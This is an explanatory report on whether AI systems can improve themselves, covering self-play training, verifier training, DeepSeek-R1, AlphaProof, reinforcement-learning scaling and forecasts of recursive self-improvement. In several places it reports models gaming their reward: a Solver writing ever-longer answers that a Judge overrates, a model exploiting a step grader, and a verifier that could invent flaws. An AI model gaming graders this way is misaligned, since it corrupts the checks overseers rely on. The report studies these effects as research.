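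Chen and colleagues also used 90 olympiad problems that Qwen3-8B had failed eight times but could solve with hints based on the textbooks. After training with the best method, the model solved only 7% of them without hints. They conclude that better methods are needed, not more data or compute. But the textbooks may be less sufficient than this implies, because a stronger model wrote the hints after seeing the solutions, and picking the right ideas out of 11 textbooks is a large part of solving such a problem. With hints from a different model, Qwen3-8B solved 62% of the problems.

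### Six rounds of SCOPE

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) extends self-play to tasks without a single right answer, such as reports, plans and summaries. A Challenger reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it. A frozen copy of the original model, the Judge, reads the same article and writes a list of criteria for a good response. The Solver doesn't see the article and has to search for the information. The Judge then grades the Solver's response against the criteria.

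The Challenger's reward is highest when the Solver meets half the criteria on average. The loop needs no human-written tasks, but the articles keep supplying information from outside the model.

Kwan and colleagues ran six rounds with Qwen3-8B. A separate model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded it on eight sets of test tasks:

| Round | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7 | |
| 1 | 39.7 | 2.0 |
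| 2 | 41.9 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 43.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 43.9 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 44.4 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 44.8 | 0.4 |

Kwan and colleagues describe this as sustainable self-improvement, but the gains shrink quickly. As an illustration, suppose they continue as a geometric series. From the third round to the sixth, each gain was about 0.69 times the previous one. All future rounds together would then add

0.4 × 0.69 / (1 − 0.69) ≈ 0.9 points

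and the score would level off near 45.7.

Six rounds can't establish that such a limit exists. Gains of 2.4/(n − 1), where n is the number of the round, fit the last four rounds about as well. These gains are 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 for those rounds, and their sum would grow without limit as the rounds continued. By round 100, the score would be about 52 instead of 45.7. Because the scores are rounded, the true gain could have been 0.4 in the fifth round and 0.5 in the sixth, which would mean no slowdown between them. The figures also come from a single training run, so chance could easily shift a gain by a few tenths of a point.

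In another experiment with the same model, Kwan and colleagues froze the Challenger after the first round. The next two rounds added 0.8 points, compared with 3.4 when the Challenger kept training. The Solver soon met 71% of the criteria on average, so the tasks had become too easy to teach it much.

Kwan and colleagues also removed two safeguards, one at a time. Without a check that tasks are specific and relate to the article, the Challenger drifted towards generic tasks that still earned a good reward. When they instead removed a penalty for long answers, which the Judge tends to overrate, the Solver wrote longer and longer responses until training collapsed. In both cases, the scores looked normal for two rounds and then fell below the untrained model's in the third, to 37.4 without the check and 32.8 without the penalty.

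The quality of the criteria affected the average score more than the size of the grading model. Increasing the grading model from 4 to 32 billion parameters changed the score by only 0.7 points. When a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the criteria, the score dropped by 2.8 points, because its criteria often left out specific facts and almost any response on the topic could meet them. Using a 32-billion-parameter model instead of the usual 8-billion-parameter one improved the score by 0.5 points, so a larger Judge alone would probably not have prevented the slowdown.

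### Training the verifier too

SCOPE's Judge stays the same while the Solver improves. In Sun and colleagues' equations, a verifier that improves faster raises the limit, and developers can deliberately train such a verifier.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write and assess mathematical proofs, where a right final answer isn't enough. Human experts graded an initial set of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained a verifier to predict the grades and list the flaws. The verifier could earn full reward for predicting the right grade even if it had invented the flaws, so they trained a meta-verifier to check whether reported flaws were real. They then trained a generator to write proofs that the verifier would grade highly, and to assess its own proofs honestly.

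As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder for the verifier to find. Shao and colleagues responded by spending more computation on checking:

1. The verifier examines each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier examines each reported flaw several times, and a majority decides whether it is real.
3. If enough of the harshest reviews hold up, the proof gets their grade. If no reported flaw holds up, it gets a 1. Unclear cases go to human experts or out of the dataset.
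4. The verifier trains on these grades and learns to find in one pass what had taken many.

This trains search into the model's checking rather than its answering. If one pass finds a certain flaw 30% of the time, 16 independent passes find it at least once 99.7% of the time. But if the verifier never notices a flaw, more passes don't help, and the flawed proof enters the training data as correct.

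In the last two rounds, the automatic procedure replaced human grading entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its grades agreed well with experts' judgments. The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the model hadn't merely learned to satisfy its own verifier.

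The competition results also involved a very large search, which started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. So they don't show how much the repeated training contributed, or how many more rounds of it would have helped. The approach suits proofs unusually well, because a reader can confirm a reported flaw by reading the proof, whereas a flaw in a research idea may show up only in an experiment.

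*J-Zero* (2026) extends verifier training to tasks without checkable answers by training a judge alongside the Challenger and the Solver. It still relies on predefined preference pairs, each with a better and a worse response, so even this judge doesn't learn entirely from the loop's own output.

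## What the training of frontier models shows

AI companies run the loop on much larger models than most academic groups can afford, but they rarely publish enough for others to reconstruct a round. The Chinese company DeepSeek has given one of the fullest accounts. It released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and described the training in *Nature* that September.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

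In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaGo's approach before settling on a simpler one. They had a model split its answers into reasoning steps, used Monte Carlo tree search to look for correct answers, and trained both the model and a value estimator on what the search found. Search improved answers when a pretrained value estimator guided it, but they struggled to keep improving the model by repeating the search and training.

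Guo and colleagues give two reasons why their attempt to train with search failed. Text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, so they had to cap the number of branches at each step, and the search could then get stuck on poor lines of reasoning. They also struggled to train a value estimator that could judge unfinished work. A separate model that graded each reasoning step didn't solve the problem, because steps are hard to define and the model in training learned to exploit the grader. They caution that their failures don't prove these methods can't work.

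R1-Zero was trained with the simpler approach, plain reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), starting from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. During training, it made 16 attempts at each question and was rewarded under fixed rules for right answers in the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and reached 86.7% with a majority vote over 16 attempts.

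R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, although the reward did not favour length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens late in the run, accuracy jumped. Much of the gain therefore came from teaching the model to search better within its own answer. AlphaGo Zero's training, by contrast, produced a network that played well without search.

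R1-Zero went through many more rounds than the academic experiments. DeepSeek collected 8,192 attempts at a time and took 16 training steps on them before collecting more. The full run of 10,400 steps therefore had 650 small rounds and used 5.3 million attempts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that the run took about 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computation used for pretraining.

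The starting model mattered a great deal. In early trials with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. DeepSeek also found that its pretraining data included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so the larger model, R1-Zero, may have learned some of its reasoning from them.

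To test whether reinforcement learning works without examples from a reasoning model, Guo and colleagues used it to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning can evidently produce longer reasoning without such examples, but the model's score was far below R1-Zero's.

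R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek built R1 by alternating between reinforcement learning and imitation of selected solutions. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, only 1.9 points above R1-Zero. The last stage of reinforcement learning raised R1's score by 1.7 points. Guo and colleagues call the gains from this stage in maths and programming marginal, and explain that earlier stages had already produced most of the improvement. But R1's rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, rose from 1,746 to 2,029 in the last stage, so improvement had not stopped everywhere.

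### What smaller models kept

DeepSeek also trained smaller models to imitate 800,000 samples produced with R1. These students received no reinforcement learning of their own. The last row shows a model of the same size and family as the 32-billion-parameter student, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps instead:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
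|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only, 32 billion | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

The 32-billion-parameter student reached about 90% of its teacher's scores with a twentieth of the parameters, and it easily beat the model that had to discover good reasoning for itself. However, no student matched R1, and the students learned to imitate R1's search, so they still reason at length before they answer. Guo and colleagues conclude that exceeding human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

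### AlphaProof

The closest match to AlphaZero outside games is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in the language of the proof checker Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats proving a theorem as a one-player game. A position consists of the facts available and the goals still to prove. A move is a short command that Lean either carries out or rejects. A 3-billion-parameter network proposes moves and estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search uses both to look for a complete proof.

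Lean removes several obstacles that DeepSeek faced. It computes the exact position after every move, and the search can merge moves that lead to the same position. The search also starts with a few of the network's suggestions and adds more only at positions it visits often, which keeps the number of branches manageable. When a move splits a goal into parts that all need proof, the search prioritizes the part that looks hardest.

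A theorem prover needs a supply of different problems to train on, unlike a Go program, which can start every game from the same empty board. To train AlphaProof, DeepMind used a language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still practise on them because each was a precise statement it could try to prove or disprove. Producing the statements took about 100,000 TPU-days (days of work by one of Google's AI chips), more than the 80,000 used in the main training run.

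During training, AlphaProof spent more search on problems it had failed and less on those it solved reliably. Its results on new problems kept improving, and it needed less search to reach a given success rate. By the end, it solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with 300 search simulations each. Earlier versions of the network could not solve that many even with far more search. This is strong evidence that training built what search had found into the network, because the versions compared come from a single training run.

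For harder problems, DeepMind runs the loop again on practice material made for each of them. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of a problem, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on these variants and keeps returning to the original. A single run can cover several such problems at once, and DeepMind used this option for the results below. The table compares the method with ordinary search on Olympiad problems and on problems from the Putnam competition:

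| Method | Computation per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Between 2 minutes and 12 hours, each tenfold increase in search added a little over 4 points. Between 12 hours of search and 500 days of training on variants, each tenfold increase added about 5 points. Search usually brings smaller gains as it gets longer, so the extra training probably helped. But Hubert and colleagues report no results for search alone beyond 12 TPU-hours, so their data don't show how much a 500-day search would have achieved.

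Training on variants also takes so much computation that 160 problems, at 500 TPU-days each, use as much as AlphaProof's entire main training run. Even with this training and an exact verifier, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the Olympiad problems in number theory but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics.

### Returns to more reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues studied how a language model's accuracy grows with the computation spent on RLVR. They describe it with an S-shaped curve:

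R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate after an amount of computation C, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, the model achieves 80% of the possible gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

The experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. The best method's estimated maximum success rate was 61% on new problems from the same collection.

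That ceiling depends on the method and the model. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the estimated ceiling of a simpler method from 52% to 61%. Larger batches and longer answers also raised it. A much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Several other popular changes mainly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. The experiments used additional compute to repeat the same 52,000 or so problems, so the curves don't show what a steady supply of new problems would have added.

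*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) questions whether most training runs go far enough to reveal a ceiling. It compares the S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling of computation adds the same number of points. Both fitted the measurements almost perfectly and reliably predicted maths results at up to twice the computation used for the fit. Predictions for programming and planning were less stable.

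An invented example shows why a good fit says little about the ceiling. The S-curve here starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 80% and uses B = 1. The straight line gains 10 points per doubling:

| Computation, relative to C_mid | 0.5× | 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× | 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 40% | 50% | 60% | 68% | 73% | 76% |
| Straight line | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

A developer who stopped at 2× could not tell the two apart, and even at 4× the difference might be lost in noise.

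For the largest models, outsiders have to rely on the charts that companies choose to publish. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) uses OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. Letting o1 reason 100 times longer raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ten times more reinforcement learning therefore raised the score about as much as letting the model reason three times longer.

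Here, extra training replaces much less search than it does in board games. In Jones's Hex experiments, ten times more training replaced about fifteen times more search. The comparison is loose, because Jones could choose the best network size for each budget, while reinforcement learning of language models usually starts from a finished pretrained model. Still, it suggests that the loop trains the results of search into language models far less efficiently than into Hex networks.

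Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total computation used in training because the starting amount was tiny. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the computation used for pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. Once it uses as much computation as pretraining, as xAI's charts suggested for Grok 4 in July 2025, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord therefore expected reinforcement learning to stop yielding gains for little extra computation soon after GPT-5.

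Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's estimate rests on very little data. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and the slopes come from a handful of points. Better methods could also change the exchange rate. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best method improved more than twice as fast as ordinary GRPO, though at much smaller scale. Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning lets models complete some long tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of reasoning.

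Ord's figure is best read as a rough description of OpenAI's methods in 2024 and 2025. He notes that companies often keep such training curves confidential, and he knew of none from OpenAI for any benchmark except AIME.

### Training the next model on the last one's answers

Some AI commentators expected self-training of language models to stall quickly. They had seen it stop working after two or three rounds. Much like the sharpening theory, their explanation was that the model learns nothing new about the world and soon can no longer identify its better answers.

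Song and colleagues' experiments support the commentators' argument for models that grade themselves, since the benefit of self-grading all but vanished within two or three rounds. The argument doesn't describe R1-Zero, which improved over hundreds of small rounds. R1-Zero's answers were checked against an answer key, so its training didn't depend on its own judgment. The argument is therefore a good account of loops without an outside verifier, but not of loops with a reliable one.

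In January 2025, soon after OpenAI presented o3, some people argued more optimistically that a reasoning model is most valuable as a source of training data for its successor. When the model solves a hard problem after many false starts, developers can remove the dead ends and train the next model on the clean solution. A company might keep its most expensive model private, use it to produce data, and sell a smaller model trained on that data. Supporters of this view conceded that the method might produce one large jump in test scores, followed by slower progress.

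Developers have disclosed that they use one model's outputs to train the next, which fits part of this argument. DeepSeek trained R1 on selected solutions from earlier stages, then used R1's outputs to train the smaller models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its researchers said they had used earlier models such as o3 to create some of the new model's training material.

It is harder to tell how much this contributes, because DeepSeek's report and OpenAI's statement don't give all the figures needed to calculate the retained share for a round.

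### Whether later models need less search

If training builds search into successive models, later models should need less computation to reach the same results. Epoch AI offers one comparison on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score.

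The cost fell by less, about a factor of three, because each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost roughly three times as much. The newer model wrote far fewer tokens but, if prices reflect computation, used more computation for each one. Across a range of tasks, Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 per year.

Compiled search is only one possible cause. Epoch AI also lists better chips, more efficient ways of running models, and training that rewards concise reasoning. Smaller models trained on larger ones' outputs tend to do especially well on benchmarks, so the estimate may overstate the savings on real work. Language models have also become much better at reasoning in a single pass, without writing anything down, which is close to what compiled search would look like. But Epoch AI doesn't think reinforcement learning is the main reason,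 and suggests that the improvement may require larger models.

Large teams of agents raise the same question on a bigger scale. Suppose 10,000 agents all work together for 100 hours and prove an open conjecture. That is 1 million agent-hours, or about 114 years of work for one agent. A later model that found such a proof in a thousandth of the time would seem to have absorbed a great deal of search.

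But repeating that search with a later model would be a poor test. If the first team had published its proof, the later model might have been trained on it, and recalling a proof is much easier than finding one. A fair test would give old and new models the same unsolved problems, or problems whose solutions were never released, and count all the computation, including what the failed agents used. It would also need many problems, because a single search can succeed early by luck.

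### Why the causes are hard to separate

A company usually changes several things at once between one frontier model and the next. The new model may be larger, train on more data, use better methods and learn from its predecessor's answers. The main source of improvement also shifts. Ord's companion essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing how companies mainly scaled up pretraining from 2020 to 2023 and then turned to reinforcement learning in 2024.

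The same problem affects measurements of overall progress. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks by how long they take people, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half of the time. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, finds that this length had been doubling about every 3.5 months, compared with every 7 months in METR's original estimate. More reinforcement learning could explain the faster growth, but so could longer reasoning, and part of it may be measurement error. The tasks also come from programming, where companies concentrate their efforts.

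These causes can depend on one another, in which case no single number describes how much each contributed. Suppose a company trains four versions of a new model, with the following invented scores:

| | Without the old model's answers | With the old model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same size as the old model | 40% | 45% |
| Larger | 50% | 70% |

The old model's answers add 5 points at the original size and 20 points at the larger one. Outsiders see only that the old model scores 40% and the new one 70%, so they can't tell whether the loop contributed 5 points, 20 points or something in between. DeepSeek's early trials suggest that the benefit of training can depend on model size in this way, because the same kind of reinforcement learning that failed on its small models worked well on its large ones.

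A company could measure the loop's contribution by training two successors with the same size, methods and total computation, and giving only one of them the old model's answers. It would have to repeat this over several generations to find out how long the gains last. DeepSeek's two 32-billion-parameter models come closest to such a comparison, but that experiment shows how much a model can learn from a teacher about twenty times its size, rather than from a predecessor of its own size.

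## What the evidence implies for forecasts of recursive improvement

Forecasters disagree about how much of AI's recent progress comes from self-improvement, partly because companies change many things between one model and the next. Some assume that AlphaGo Zero's loop will work for general-purpose models, while others assume that AI systems will take over AI research, including the invention of better loops. The plateaus in earlier experiments are a serious problem for forecasts based on the loop and a smaller one for forecasts about automated research.

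### Forecasts that extend AlphaGo Zero's loop

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing since 2008 about whether AI would improve suddenly or gradually. When DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, Yudkowsky counted it as evidence for sudden improvement. The program discarded human knowledge of Go and surpassed its predecessors within days, despite having a simpler design. Yudkowsky's main argument had been about AI that redesigns itself, but he thought AlphaGo Zero showed that very fast gains could happen even without self-redesign. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task, so a big jump there is weak evidence about systems that need many different skills.

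Reinforcement learning has since succeeded in maths and programming as well as games, which supports Yudkowsky's view. But it has worked best where a program can check the answers, and Hanson's doubt still applies to most other work.

Toby Ord made the most explicit case for a general version of the loop in his 2025 essay for Forethought. Each new model would learn to give directly the answers that the last one reached by long reasoning. Ord thought this might improve a language model a great deal, with less time between rounds than between major pretraining runs. He also wrote that the process could fail if it plateaued quickly, needed much larger networks each time, took too long per round, took too many rounds, or required years of engineering.

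Early plateaus are common, especially in loops where the model judges its own outputs. The need for larger networks also seems real, since chess policy networks still play hundreds of rating points below the same networks with search. The number of rounds was less of an obstacle for DeepSeek, which fitted 650 small rounds into a single training run. However, DeepSeek's model learned to reason at greater length, whereas in Ord's scenario each new model learns to give the answers directly, without the reasoning. Nobody has shown that Ord's version works for many rounds on hard problems.

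*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, includes a similar loop. A fictional company spends a lot of computation on each task, trains its next model on the results, and repeats. This works best for maths and programming until the models become good enough at judging more subjective work. Much of the loop's power in the scenario depends on the assumption that models will improve in this way. The experiments with self-judging models give that assumption only limited support, although larger models were better judges and developers can also train the judge.

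### Repeating a loop and redesigning it

In a fixed loop, developers choose the network, the search and the training method once, and further rounds change only the weights. In the Hex experiments, each additional 500 Elo took ten times as much compute. A stronger Hex player can't change that relationship, because it doesn't make the computer faster or improve the training method. It does produce better search results, but the measured relationship already includes their effect.

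An AI system that does AI research could change the rate of improvement, as people have repeatedly done with advances such as KataGo's training methods and the Chessformer's network design. A plateau in a fixed training loop therefore doesn't prove that progress must stop. But AlphaGo Zero's improvement isn't evidence that AI can make such changes, because the program never altered its own network design or search procedure.

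People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for both processes. Two researchers at METR (July 2026) point out that some writers apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to its own improvement, which would include AlphaGo Zero. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the strictest sense, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says the company has not built one yet. The METR researchers avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and instead ask how strong the feedback is.

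### How strong the feedback has to be

An invented example shows why the strength of the feedback matters. Every gain in ability is the same size, but each takes three times as much work as the one before. The first takes a year. The table shows how many years each gain takes, depending on how much it speeds up the research that follows:

| Gain | Work needed | No speed-up | Each gain speeds up research 1.5 times | Each gain speeds up research 4 times |
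|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 3rd | 9 | 9 | 4 | 0.56 |
| 4th | 27 | 27 | 8 | 0.42 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 15 | 2.7 |

The "no speed-up" column resembles a fixed loop. With a speed-up of 1.5, AI really is accelerating its own development, yet each gain takes twice as long as the last (3/1.5). With a speed-up of 4, each takes three quarters as long as the last, and the total never exceeds

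1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 years

Infinitely many gains would fit into four years. That can't happen in reality, so the pattern would have to break at some point, but AI might improve enormously first.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, applies this reasoning to a world in which AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of computers. "Software" here means everything except the hardware, including algorithms, data and training methods. It doubles when the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, or when the researchers improve by an equally useful amount. The parameter r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling then takes

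2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. If r is above 1, progress speeds up. If r is below 1, it slows down, and at exactly 1 it continues at a steady exponential rate. In the invented example, r is about 0.37 with a speed-up of 1.5 and about 1.26 with a speed-up of 4.

Software could improve dramatically even if progress slowed. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, and software would improve about 30-fold in ten months. If r were 3, the same improvement would take about ten weeks.

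### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing past growth in a field's human research workforce with growth in the efficiency of its algorithms. The best data, from Epoch AI, give 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other areas are 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming and 0.8 for computer chess. Chess is the area closest to the loops that started this debate, and the only one of the five with a central estimate below the threshold. Eth and Davidson consider it less relevant to frontier AI than image recognition.

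Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from the figure for image recognition and adjusts it several times:

| Reason for adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate for image recognition | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools bring further gains | × 1.45 | about 4 |
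| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | about 3 |
| No larger computers for which to find new algorithms | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out by about 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance of initial acceleration. The adjustments are large compared with the estimate's distance from 1, the threshold for acceleration. Without the adjustment for fine-tuning, prompting and tools, the estimate would be about 0.8, and progress would slow down. The data therefore don't show whether the true value is above or below 1.

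### How large an explosion might be

Forethought also simulated how far the process would go. The simulation begins when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. Software progress then jumps to between 2 and 32 times its recent pace, with a median of 8. These figures come from a survey of five researchers, interviews, a simple economic model and a good deal of judgment. The value of r falls as software approaches its limits, which Forethought guesses are 6 to 16 factors of ten away.

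Forethought's model gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. Forethought estimates that the model gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the median scenario in *AI 2027*.

These estimates depend much less on compounding than the word "explosion" suggests. Forethought assumes that half of recent progress came from more compute, which stays fixed in the simulation, so three years of overall progress in one year requires software progress at six times the recent pace. If the range for the initial jump is right, the probability of a jump of at least six times is about 60%, and the probability of at least 20 times, enough for ten years of progress in one year, is about 17%. With no later acceleration or slowdown, the results would be close to the full simulation's 57%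 and 18%. Acceleration matters in individual runs, but slowdowns roughly offset it across all of them.

At Forethought's median values, acceleration would start out mild. In the full model, which corrects for parallel researchers getting in each other's way, each doubling is only about 3% quicker than the last. So much of the forecast depends on how much the first fully automated research team would speed up progress.

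That speed-up depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a fixed supply of computers. Forethought's model gives labour and compute equal weight, so ten times more labour makes research about 3.2 times faster (the square root of 10). If every experiment needed a fixed amount of both, ten times more labour alone would not make research any faster. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Labour can readily replace compute in one version of their analysis, but not in the other, which accounts for useful experiments growing with the size of frontier models. Four companies over ten years provide too little data to choose between the two versions.

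### The case for diminishing returns

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects models to become central to their own development, but with losses along the way that keep the trend closer to linear than exponential. He expects friction to break all three assumptions he identifies behind a runaway loop: that models can keep improving themselves, that each improvement leads to a larger one, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency as it continues.

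His best argument is that AI agents can currently automate work on a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best human researchers make many ideas work together. In the later stages of training, most of the difficulty is in gaining the last few points of performance without damaging other abilities. Experiments on language models show this danger. In one, repeated training on school maths made a model much worse at medical questions.

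Lambert also cites Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. The supporting evidence is that patents per person peaked between 1850 and 1900. This evidence is weak because a count of patents doesn't measure their value, and technology has advanced considerably since 1900.

The writer Ramez Naam made a related argument years earlier, that designing a mind may get harder faster than the designers get smarter. Suppose twice the intelligence takes four times the work, and a mind twice as intelligent works twice as fast. Each doubling then takes twice as long as the last, which corresponds to an r of 0.5.

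Eth and Davidson would agree with the arithmetic. Their model already includes diminishing returns and the loss of efficiency from adding more researchers in parallel. In Forethought's version, 30 times as many researchers make software progress only 2.8 times faster. The disagreement is about the size of these effects, and a general argument that research gets harder can't show that r is below 1. METR's July note reviews several things that might slow progress, including shortages of data, compute and experiments. Its two writers, who also co-wrote a paper on the economics of the question, don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

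Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare a research agent to a robot that picks the apples it can reach. An agent can produce a burst of gains and then run out, after which more time won't help much. A better agent can find gains that the first could not. In this model, early successes show that the agents are useful, but a forecaster also has to know whether each generation's abilities grow faster than the remaining gains get harder to find.

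### Tests of AI as a researcher

*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested one part of AI research, the choice of training data. Four AI agents had up to 16 hours and $500 of training to improve a 35-billion-parameter base model on each of six benchmarks. They wrote training data, saw how the trained model scored, and tried again. They could not change the training code, and every attempt started from the same base model, so only the agents' knowledge could carry over from one attempt to the next.

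| Benchmark | Untrained model | Worst agent's result | Best agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 12% | 33% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7% | 5% | 22% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0% | 1% | 9% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 61% | 52% | 65% |
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 30% | 33% | 53% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 1% | 6% | 20% |

The best agents clearly produced useful training data, partly because Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, supplied them all with worked examples. The agents also chose their best version using the same tasks on which Meng and colleagues later tested it.

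It is less clear that the agents learned from feedback. A later attempt beat the first in 14 of 24 runs (58%), which Meng and colleagues present as a sign of research ability. But half the runs had five or more valid attempts. If the attempts had been independent draws, with no learning between them, a later one should have beaten the first about three quarters of the time.

Of the 23 runs that continued after reaching their best score, 18 ended below it. This is weaker evidence of decline than it seems, because the best of several noisy scores will usually be higher than the last. The agents sometimes made real discoveries. On AIME, one agent scored below 15% in eight attempts and then scored 55%.

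Meng and colleagues also ran a small trial that was closer to self-improvement, in which an agent running on the model Kimi K2.6 tried to improve Kimi K2.6. Over several attempts, the trained models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 8% to 21%, but the untrained model scored 33%. The agent then trained a version on a single short example, with settings chosen to change almost nothing. This version should have scored close to 33%, but it scored 22%. With only 100 tasks, luck could explain part of the gap, and something in the test setup may explain the rest. The agent failed to improve the model, but the trial isn't good evidence that the agent's best data made the model worse.

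*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes another test, in which agents received research questions from unpublished conference papers and the papers' authors judged the results. The agents handled the engineering but did poorly at the rest. They kept going when an approach had obviously failed and made little use of feedback.

Researchers, whether human or AI, also have to choose which ideas deserve an expensive experiment, and the verifier problem applies to those choices too. A program can check in seconds whether code runs, but finding out whether a research direction was worthwhile can take months and a large training run. A loop that trains models on quick checks will improve their engineering sooner than their research judgment.

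### The speed-up at Anthropic

AI with weak research judgment can still speed up research if people provide the judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI is accelerating its own development. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic that year to find out how much AI was helping there.

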